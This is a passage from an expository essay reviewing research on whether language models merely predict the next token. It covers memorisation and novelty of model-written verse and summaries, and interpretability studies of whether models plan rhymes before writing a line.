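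So expectations about what people write influenced GPT-4's answers, as its training objective would lead one to predict, and it was not simply shifting letters. A person decoding a message also guesses ahead, and readers routinely miss a misprint in a familiar phrase, so the influence of probability doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, but it does show that success on ordinary examples can overstate how general an ability is. McCoy and colleagues also write that it becomes remarkable that these systems can do rot-13 at all if one takes seriously that they are statistical next-word predictors.

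In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same team repeated some of the tests on o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning models", which OpenAI trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer or the task was probable, and it needed fewer intermediate steps in those cases. Developers have released much stronger models since, and neither set of results measures how much of the effect remains in them.

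### A task that prediction training failed to teach

Critics often make a simpler argument from the objective, that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a wrong token at each step, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think this misses the deeper problem. The calculation assumes a model that has learned to predict each token well but makes occasional errors while generating text. Such a model might have a good plan, and a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct the errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether next-token training can fail to teach the plan in the first place.

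The test is a puzzle about a star-shaped map, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one path, and all the connections in scrambled order, and must write out the route from the centre to the goal. If the centre is 7, the goal is 18, and the paths are 7–25–9–18 and 7–12–40–3, the answer is "7, 25, 9, 18". The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 18, since only one connection leads into each point.

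During training, however, the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. Given "25", it can get "9" by looking up the connection that starts at 25. This trick works for every step after the first, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The first step, the choice between 25 and 12, requires looking ahead, and once the model has mastered the trick, the rest of the route no longer helps it learn how to make that choice.

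The team tested small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. They were right about half the time with two paths and about a fifth of the time with five. To check for the cheat, the team started the models on a random first step. On most maps, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

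Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the researchers had the models write the route backwards, from goal to centre, even models with no earlier training learned the task. When they hid the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the model had to produce the whole route from the map alone, some models solved some of the easier maps, but more often the task was too hard for them to learn.

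The result bears on Hinton's claim that training a system to predict well forces it to understand, because training pushed these models towards a shortcut that made them bad at the one prediction that mattered. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues for a view like Hinton's with the example of a physics professor who thinks in silence and then answers a student. But the transcript contains only the answer, and the star maps show that a learner may not be able to reconstruct the missing steps from it.

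This result doesn't show that next-token predictors can't plan. The maps are artificial, and the models had to commit to a first step without writing out any intermediate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is compatible with earlier findings that models can learn otherwise unlearnable tasks when the training text spells out the intermediate steps. They also conjecture that prediction training would produce dull stories, because an author has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict it will later resolve, but they say this would be hard to test. A rhymed couplet poses a smaller problem of the same kind, since the last word constrains the words before it, and researchers have been able to check what a trained model does when it writes one.

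### "Three plus five equals"

Arguments from the training objective have also led to predictions that failed. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller predicted that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". They printed GPT-2's failed attempts to illustrate their argument that arithmetic requires a link between words and something outside the text, which a model trained only on text doesn't have.

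The claim was wrong as a forecast of what such a model could do. Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in the same year, reported that it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy when the prompt included a few solved examples. Its only training was text prediction, so a defender can't reply that post-training had made it something other than a pure language model. They might say that of current chatbots, which do far harder mathematics.

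The mistake was probably to assume that text can refer to arithmetic but not demonstrate it. Sums follow rules, and correct sums in the training text show those rules, so a model can learn the pattern without ever counting apples. Bender and Koller's main argument, which is about meaning, still stands, because a pocket calculator also outputs 8 without understanding numbers. But they can't use the sum to illustrate that argument, because if a right answer wouldn't have shown that GPT-2 understood numbers, its wrong answer wasn't evidence that it didn't.

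A model can get arithmetic wrong for reasons unrelated to understanding. Millière and Buckner point out that GPT-3 reads "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which makes adding long numbers awkward. A model can also get a sum right without understanding it. "Three plus five equals eight" is so common that a plain n-gram table built from enough text would complete it correctly.

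## Are the poems and summaries recalled from the training text?

Few couplets appear in writing as often as "three plus five equals eight". A rough calculation shows that there are far more possible couplets than any training set could hold.

Suppose that a writer has 20 plausible choices for each token. The number of possible passages is then

$$20^{10} \approx 10^{13} \ \text{for ten tokens}, \qquad 20^{20} \approx 10^{26} \ \text{for twenty tokens.}$$

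The training set of a large model has roughly $10^{13}$ tokens, so it contains at most $10^{13}$ passages of any given length, one starting at each token. There are about as many plausible ten-token lines, so the training set could hold all of them only if it contained nothing else and never repeated a line. The couplet about the kettle and the sleeping town is about twenty tokens long, counting punctuation. The training set could hold at most one in ten trillion of the plausible passages of that length.

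This rules out verbatim lookup as a general way of writing verse or summaries. A program that searched the training text for the last twenty tokens and copied whatever came next would nearly always find no match. Block's imaginary machine, which stores whole conversations, would need far more entries.

The calculation doesn't rule out recombining familiar phrases. With 20 choices per token there are only 160,000 four-token phrases, and a training set is long enough to contain each of them millions of times. A model could join such phrases into a line that nobody had written. The calculation also treats the 20 choices as equally likely, which they aren't. After "once upon a", nearly everyone writes "time". If writers really had about five choices per token, there would be about $10^{14}$ twenty-token passages, only ten times the size of the training set, and a model that favours common wording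 would sometimes produce a passage that already exists. Researchers therefore have to measure how much models copy.

### How long are the familiar stretches?

The usual method is to take every n-gram, or sequence of *n* words, in a generated text and count the ones that never occur in the training data.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports such counts for models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Only 2% to 3% of the models' two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in human text from the same source that the models had not seen. For three-word sequences, 17% to 22% were new in the models' text and 31% in the human text. But most of the models' five-word sequences were new, as were nearly all of those longer than six words, a higher share than in the human text. The models mostly combined familiar word pairs into new sentences.

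*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), a later study with bigger models and more data, partly reversed this result. It compared text from the open model Pythia-12B with human documents written after the model's training data ended. Sequences longer than four words were less often new in the model's text than in the human text, and larger models wrote less new text than smaller ones. Many of the copied sequences came from software licences and standard computer code. One of them, 64 items long, loads some Linux libraries and occurs 213,000 times in the training data. People copy that sort of text too, so it is weak evidence about whether models copy verse.

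Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested verse, though only single lines. They gave models instructions such as which literary device to use, then checked the results against each model's own training data. In lines by OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had gone through post-training, 70.5% of the five-word sequences were new, compared with 41.3% for the same model before post-training and 35.8% for the human lines in the dataset. The human figure seems suspiciously low, perhaps because some of those lines come from poems on the web that the training data contains whole. That would make the model look more original by comparison. GPT-4o graded the lines for quality and gave the post-trained model almost the same score as the human writers, which suggests that its lines were not just unusual strings of words.

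### The Creativity Index

The best-known measurement of this kind is less favourable to the models. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) suspected that much of language models' apparent creativity comes from what people wrote on the web. They tried to rebuild texts from snippets of existing writing and scored each text by how much they could not rebuild.

The score is calculated from *L*-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that are not part of any sequence of *L* or more words found in a reference collection. For example, the line "and no one stirred in all the town" has eight words. Suppose the longest sequences from it that occur on the web are "in all the town" and "and no one".

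- For *L* = 3, both sequences count as matches and only "stirred" is left over, so the uniqueness is 1/8.
- For *L* = 4, only "in all the town" counts, which leaves four words and a uniqueness of 4/8.
- For *L* = 5, nothing matches and the uniqueness is 1.

The Creativity Index adds these values up over a range of lengths from $a$ to $b$:

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{L=a}^{b} \text{uniq}(x, L)$$

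Added up from 3 to 5, the line would score 0.125 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.625 out of a possible 3. Looking up every sequence in a long text separately would take too long, so Lu and colleagues wrote a faster search program. If a sequence occurs in the collection, the same sequence without its first word does too, so the program can move through a text from left to right with at most two lookups per word.

For poetry, Lu and colleagues took popular modern poems from the website PoemHunter.com and asked models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, to continue a human poem from its opening sentence. The reference collection held 900 million web documents. They excluded documents that copied or quoted the human poems, because a poem already on the web would otherwise score zero. Human poets scored 31.1% higher than the models on average. The gap was 52.2% for novels and 115.3% for speeches. In a test of different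 prompts, telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference.

So the poets used fewer ready-made phrases than the models did. But the index measures how much of a text is made up of familiar phrases, whether or not the writer copied them. A poet who writes "in all the town" without having read it anywhere gets the same score as a model that took it from a ballad. The poets were also a demanding comparison, because readers had already picked out their poems by making them popular on PoemHunter.

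Exact matching can also miss copying. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) argues that measures of word overlap may treat a paraphrase as new. Lu and colleagues had partly dealt with this in a second test on novels by counting close paraphrases as matches. The gap between people and models grew from 52.2% to 102.5%, so some of the models' longer phrases were new in wording but not in content.

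The two studies that looked at post-training disagree about its effect. Lu and colleagues found that training on human feedback lowered the index by 30.1% on average, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found more new sequences after post-training. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the reference texts, since Lu and colleagues searched the web at large and they themselves searched the models' training data. They also compared only one pair of models, so the question is open.

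Most of these models are now old, but the index is still in use. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it with a collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens, much less text than a large current model trains on, so a copied phrase could easily go unnoticed.

### New wording and good wording

The Creativity Index can detect copying, but it doesn't measure whether the writing is worthwhile, since a line of random words would get nearly the highest possible score.

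Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, examined how closely new wording and creativity are related. They hired 26 professional writers to closely read passages of about 400 words. In the main study, half of the passages came from *New Yorker* fiction, and open models wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. A smaller follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The writers produced 8,618 annotations.

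The researchers then calculated how unusual each expression was, given the counts in a model's training text. About 91% of the expressions in the most unusual quarter were not creative by the writers' standard. Creative expressions were rare everywhere, though, and the writers called an expression original in only about 7% of the annotations. Each standard deviation of unusualness roughly doubled the odds that an expression was creative, but unusual wording was still a poor guide to any single case. A writer marked "Even when you're here, you're not here" as creative because it shows the narrator's emotional distance from his partner, although it consists of very ordinary word sequences. GPT-5 wrote of blessings in a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", which is new but didn't make sense in its context.

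Saakyan and colleagues also found that in text by the open models, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. The human text showed no such relation. This is some evidence that the models had difficulty producing expressions that were both original and appropriate. However, the study covered fiction and avoided poetry, because judgments of poetry's creativity are more subjective.

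So a critic cannot infer from familiar phrases that a couplet is a mere patchwork, since people make good lines from familiar phrases.

### Poems that models can recite

Models store some poems almost word for word. In *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024) gave GPT-4 the title, author and first line of poems from a collection of more than 4,000 and asked for the next five lines. They counted a poem as memorised if any five consecutive words of the output also occurred in the poem. This is a lenient test, but when 300 poems were checked by hand, the method was right 97% of the time. By this test, GPT-4 had memorised 41% of the poems.

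Poems are easy to memorise because they are short and people copy them from site to site. Walsh and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training set of three trillion tokens, and found lines from the poems they were studying on GitHub and Reddit as well as on poetry sites. But 57% of the poems did not appear in Dolma, including more than half of those GPT-4 had memorised. GPT-4 must have learned those from other sources, perhaps books.

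Language models are much more likely to recall a poem if the poet is famous. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT for 240 poems by 60 poets, and ChatGPT produced 72 of them with the best prompt. Of the factors they tested, the best predictor of success was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of the *Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard textbook.

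Later models recite much better. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models a line from Shakespeare's sonnets, with web search off, and asked for the next one. Allowing for small differences, GPT-5.2 supplied it 92.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.3%. The rules of the sonnet don't determine Shakespeare's exact words, so the models must have recalled them. GPT-5.2 succeeded only 44.5% of the time with the Persian poet Hafez and 2.6% with Saadi, who is also among the most famous poets in Persian. Both wrote the same kind of poem in the same language, so Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh suspect that the training data contain much less of Saadi, but they could not inspect the data.

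GPT-5.2 picked the correct line of Saadi from three options 85.5% of the time, even though the wrong options were matched for metre. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that a sense of style or theme may explain part of that success, but the result suggests that a model can retain more of a poem than it can recite.

A model that has memorised a poem also doesn't always recite it. D'Souza and Mimno gave PaLM, a Google model, only the first line of Langston Hughes's "I, Too". PaLM continued "I, too, sing America" with amber waves of grain and people who had come to build a new life, none of which is in the poem. When they asked for the poem by first line and author, PaLM recited it correctly. The invented version is a good example of stitching, since it still borrows material such as the amber waves, which come from "America the Beautiful".

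### Copying in new verse

A model that can recite a poem on request does not necessarily copy when asked for a new one. In *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024) tested for such copying. They trained 36 models on English or German quatrains (four-line stanzas), had each write 1,000 of its own, and compared these with the training poems, counting near-copies as copies.

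None of the 36 models copied a quatrain. Thirteen copied couplets, but these never made up more than 0.15% of a model's output. The models copied single lines more often, up to 8.7% of lines for a German model and 5.6% for an English one. Larger models usually copied somewhat more than smaller ones of the same design.

*ByGPT5* (2022) had found more copying in an earlier experiment with the same collection of poems, where over 3% of the English quatrains from a medium-sized GPT-2 were copies. Repetition may explain part of the difference. The original collection included every run of four consecutive lines, so one line could appear in four quatrains. Chen and colleagues removed the overlaps and stopped training before the models began to fit the poems too closely.

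The experiment has two limits. Chen and colleagues searched only the quatrains, so they would have counted a line as new even if the model remembered it from its first phase of training. The models were also small by current standards and often failed to rhyme. For the models behind chatbots, *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) treats the influence of memorised poems on new ones as an open question.

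The evidence suggests that language models rarely copy long passages into new verse, though they often borrow phrases and occasionally a whole line. That is enough to reject the strong claim that a model's poems are old poems or large pieces of them. When a line is new, the model can't have copied its rhyme along with it from the training text, so it must have arrived at the rhyme in some other way.

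### Summaries from memory

A model might draw on memory for a summary by reproducing one that somebody else wrote, or by putting a plot it has stored into new words. Checking the summary for phrases that also appear in the training text can reveal the first but not the second.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries written from memory with summaries written from the full text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote detailed summaries of 25 famous books, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Don Quixote* and *Dracula*. For each book, each model wrote five summaries given only the title and author, and five given the full text and an instruction to ignore any prior knowledge of the book. The same two models then judged every summary from memory against every summary from the text, which makes 25 comparisons per book. A book's score could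 range from −25, if the summary from the text always won, to +25, if the one from memory always did.

The text won on average for both models and both judges, and many books scored below −20. There were four notable exceptions:

- For the *Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet*, memory won clearly when Gemini wrote the summaries (19 to 25) but not when GPT-4.1 did (−3 to −25).
- For *Ulysses*, memory won in most configurations.
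- For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has close to half a million words, memory scored above 20 in some of them.

The summaries from memory may have won mainly because Gemini handled the full text poorly, rather than because it recalled the books well. In samples, the researchers found that some of its summaries from the text of the *Divine Comedy* were incomplete, although the model had not run out of space. Fu and colleagues suggest this happened because Gemini tended to go chapter by chapter and the poem has a great many chapters. For *Monte Cristo*, they point to models' known tendency to neglect material in the middle of a very long input.

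The judging was also lenient, because the judges had to choose the more complete of two summaries without seeing the book. An invented duel would have counted as an extra event. The human check of the four exceptional books generally supported the judges' choices, but the study does not establish that the summaries from memory were accurate. It does show that a model can write a long and plausible plot summary of *Hamlet* without being given the play.

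In *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), language models' summaries of novels had little more wording in common with Wikipedia's than chance and the genre would produce. The study collected 150 novels with human-written plot summaries from Wikipedia and had nine models, from small open ones to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise each novel with and without its text. It measured overlap with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, and the models' averages were between 1.9 and 6.8. For comparison, Wikipedia summaries of two different novels scored 1.2 against each other.

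The researchers also matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The table gives averages over all nine models for prompts that gave no extra instructions on how to write a summary.

| | Wikipedia's summaries | Models with the text | Models with the title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with Wikipedia (BLEU) | – | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Chapters that no sentence describes | 22% | 27% | 42% |
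| Sentences that match no chapter | 9% | 5% | 23% |
| Agreement with the order of the chapters (1 = perfect) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The summaries overlapped slightly less with Wikipedia when the models had only the title to work from. If the models had been reciting Wikipedia, the overlap should have been highest in that case. This is only a rough argument, because summaries from the title alone were shorter and BLEU penalises short texts. A low score also can't rule out that the models paraphrased Wikipedia or some other plot summary.

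The chapter figures are better evidence that the models used the text. When they had it, they covered more of the book, kept closer to its order and wrote far fewer sentences that matched nothing in it. Some of the unmatched sentences were inventions, especially from the smaller models. In the human summaries, they were often background, such as the year in which a novel is set. A language model did the matching and made mistakes, but those mistakes would have to be very lopsided to produce a difference between 5% and 23%.

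Hicke and colleagues also calculated how much attention one of the smaller models, Qwen 3.5 (9b), gave to each chapter of four of the novels while it wrote each sentence. In 63% of cases, the chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence described. The match was very good for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, and poor for *Rookwood*, which has 51. This is what one would expect if the model uses the text but does so less reliably as the text gets longer, although attention weights alone don't prove that the model used what it attended to.

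When given the full text of the novel, most of the models wrote disproportionately about its end, more than Wikipedia's contributors did and more than the models did from memory.

### Why a famous book is a poor test of reading

Asking a model to summarise a classic is a poor test of whether it can understand a long text, because it may have already learned the plot from its training text. Telling the model to ignore what it learned, as Fu and colleagues did, doesn't help much, because nobody can tell from the summary whether it did. For example, a model might summarise the first act of *Hamlet* from the supplied text and the other four from memory.

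Both studies compared summaries written with and without the text. This shows how much the text adds, but not how much of a summary written with the text still came from memory. Bad summaries are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a model leaves out the middle of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, it may have lost track of the input, or it may have relied on remembered plot summaries that leave out the middle too.

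To rule out recall, researchers can test a model on text it can't have seen, such as an unpublished story or an article written after its training. A date or a label doesn't always guarantee that the text is new to the model, because the same text can appear in several places. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* reports that 2.4% of the 1,000-token documents that were supposed to be separate from Pythia-12B's training data were in it word for word, and a quarter shared a 50-word sequence with it.

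Another test is to change a famous text. Suppose someone rewrites the last act of *Hamlet* so that Laertes never poisons his sword and the prince lives to be crowned. A model summarising from memory would report his death, so a summary that includes the coronation must have drawn on the altered text.

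## Does a model choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

A model writes the second line of a couplet from left to right, so the rhyming word comes last. It might improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it might plan, picking one or more candidate words before it starts and writing a line that leads to one of them.

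The finished poem rarely shows whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or improvised it. A missed rhyme could mean that the model improvised and got stuck, or that it planned ahead but represented sound poorly. A model could often rhyme successfully without planning, because a word like "town" fits into so many sentences.

The hypotheses make clearer predictions about the model's internal activity. If the model improvised the couplet about the kettle, no representation of "town" played any part until the last word was due, and the rhyme did not influence the choice of "no one stirred". If the model planned the couplet, a representation of "town" was active before the line began, and replacing it with a representation of another word should change the ending and probably some of the words before it.

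The line break is a natural place to look for a plan because it is the last token the model processes before it begins the new line. Attention can draw on the line break's vector at every later step, so a word represented there could influence the whole second line before the word appears in the text.

Researchers distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a model's internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word at its place in the text. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it does both. In their example, a model already represents "Austin" when it has read only "The capital of Texas". This would be forward planning without backward planning, because deleting the representation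 might stop the model from writing "Austin" later, but the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

All of this concerns plans that never appear in the text. A chatbot that writes notes before it answers can list rhymes there.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The most detailed evidence for planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. The researchers needed a way to find representations of particular words inside the model.

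The step that follows attention in each layer uses a large number of simple units called neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate this step with more legible parts. It receives the same input vector $h$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

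where $\hat{y}$ is its estimate of the neurons' combined output. The entries of $z$ are the features. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the estimate is close to the real output while nearly all features stay at zero for any given input. With so few active at once, each feature tends to respond to one identifiable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or a rhyme sound. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all the layers.

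An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features led to one output. Its nodes are mostly features, and each arrow shows how much one node directly raised or lowered another. Researchers remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes these graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the real model and observing what it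 writes.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find improvisation, with features for sound and features for sense combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit". But when they traced the word back through the graph, much of the path ran through the line break:

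1. The word "it" at the end of the first line activated features for rhyme sounds such as "it" and "et".
2. The sound features activated features for words that would complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". These were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the line break raised other features that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

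To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the candidate words at the line break and substituted others. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to use the other candidate, "habit", and wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also tried suppressing both candidates and injecting a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, at different tokens. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

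These results concern forward planning. To study backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. In this graph too, the "rabbit" features at the line break were active, and they promoted features that typically precede comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model choose a word that led towards "habit" instead, and the line about the powerful habit contains no "like". The candidate rhyme therefore influenced the words leading up to it as well as the last word.

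Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme scheme, but the model still wrote a sensible line leading to each word. Other lines are clumsier, such as one in which a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal and not just the spelling.

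The 70% figure measures how often researchers could steer the line by injecting a word, not how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or that the model may not always plan. The experiments are good evidence that one model plans some of its rhymes, but researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat them because neither the model nor its transcoder is public.

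### Where the rhyme is stored

Later studies have used open models, whose weights anyone can download. A model's name usually includes its size. Gemma2 9B, for example, has about nine billion weights.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models of between 1B and 32B, and they did it without transcoders. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected first lines ending in that sound and averaged the model's internal vectors at the end of the line. Subtracting one average from another gives a steering vector. To turn lines that end like "wing" into lines that end like "light", for example, they used

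$$s = 1.5 \times (\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}})$$

and added $s$ to the model's activity at a single token. Gemma2 9B had followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In all but a couple of models, which rhymed badly anyway, the new sound appeared about as often as the original had without steering. This is weaker evidence of successful forward planning than Maar and colleagues take it to be, because steering at "wing" changes the model's record of the sound it has to match. A model that improvised, using that record to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, would also finish with "light".

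Steering at the line break is a better test, because it doesn't change the information stored at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues found that it had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In both, it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word, probably because some information about the original sound still reached the second line directly. Gemma3 27B could complete the rhyme well when it could attend to only one of the two positions, but not when the researchers blocked its attention to both.

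Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a model stores at the line break with what it uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70B parameters. First they trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In ordinary text, a probe predicted the token eight places later no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the rhyme result doesn't reflect a general ability to look ahead.

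They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran a model on a line ending in "fear", saved its vector at the line break, and inserted that vector while the model was continuing a similar line ending in "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then rhymed with the substituted word in 63% of samples at the best layer. In all the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, but patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most of them. So these models had information about the rhyme at the line break but took the rhyme from the earlier word.

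Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Five attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer, copy it from the line's last word. Patching only that route changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, nearly as often as replacing the whole vector (63%). The percentages are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval around 63% runs from 48% to 78%). But Maar and colleagues had picked out the same model with a different method.

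In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in four much smaller models, of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters, using publicly available transcoders. He stopped each prompt at a line break, suppressed features for the expected rhyme, injected a feature for another word, and let the model write the next line. He collected 8,640 lines with and without these changes. The intervention had a strong effect, but at the start of the line rather than the end. In one set of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with the injected word "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", as the original poem required.

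Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number ending in its rhyme sound fell from 17 to none. The total rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this is weak evidence of success because many of those lines repeated "around" or started with "around" and ended in "found".

Jacopin might have missed a plan because he was looking at the wrong features, so he also ran a test without a transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. In every layer, he replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire vector at the line break with the one from the other poem. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines. The vectors differed slightly between the two poems, so the line break contained some information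 about the rhyming word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition rather than a refutation. His result agrees with what Ma and Rui found in their smaller models. When they replaced the line-break vector in all layers at once, the rhyme changed in 67% of samples from Gemma-3-27B but in no more than 7% of samples from any other model they tested.

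### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

A model could encode the need for a rhyme with "light" at the line break without this affecting the next six words it writes. Researchers therefore have to look at those words to find backward planning.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case of the same problem. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6B to 14B parameters, sentences to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely completion is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14B model got "an" right more than 80% of the time.

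In the 14B model's attribution graph, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they strengthened features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five helped the 4B and 8B models choose "an" in cases where they had failed. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models produce by default.

A model might treat "an accountant" as a fixed phrase, like one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a different task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there …". The model has to work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are", and "is 1" isn't a stock phrase. Smaller models could calculate the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

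Other work on the choice between "a" and "an" points the same way. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that a probe just before the article could predict which word the model would expect after it, with agreement among the top five candidates peaking at around 90%. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models at the question mark, which changed the planned answer in all of them, and the article changed to match the new noun. This is planning in the full sense, though only one word ahead.

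For couplets, Maar and colleagues devised what they call a regeneration test. They took a second line the model had written, removed its last word, and asked the model to complete it without the first line. For the couplet about the kettle, the model would get only "and no one stirred in all the", with nothing to rhyme with. If it still wrote "town" more often than chance, the rest of the line must have been leading to that word. All the models passed this test. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering at the line break gave similar results, which is the best evidence so far that an open model plans from that point.

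A weakness of the test is that the steering vector could have carried some subject matter as well as sound. Words that rhyme with "light" include "night" and "bright", so a line about the moon might lead towards the "-ight" sound because of its subject.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. They gave the models 985 newly generated first lines, so that the models couldn't recall the couplets. The 14B model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels were enough. Its attribution graphs suggest that it mostly improvises, beginning the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that respond to line endings in verse become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings features for the rhyme sound into the second line, where they promote a rhyming word.

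When Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line changed too, but with the sound features still altered, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning.

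They did find exceptions in a small minority of the 14B model's couplets, where a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active shortly before the word was due. When the researchers activated features like this in the middle of simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night". The larger models did this more often.

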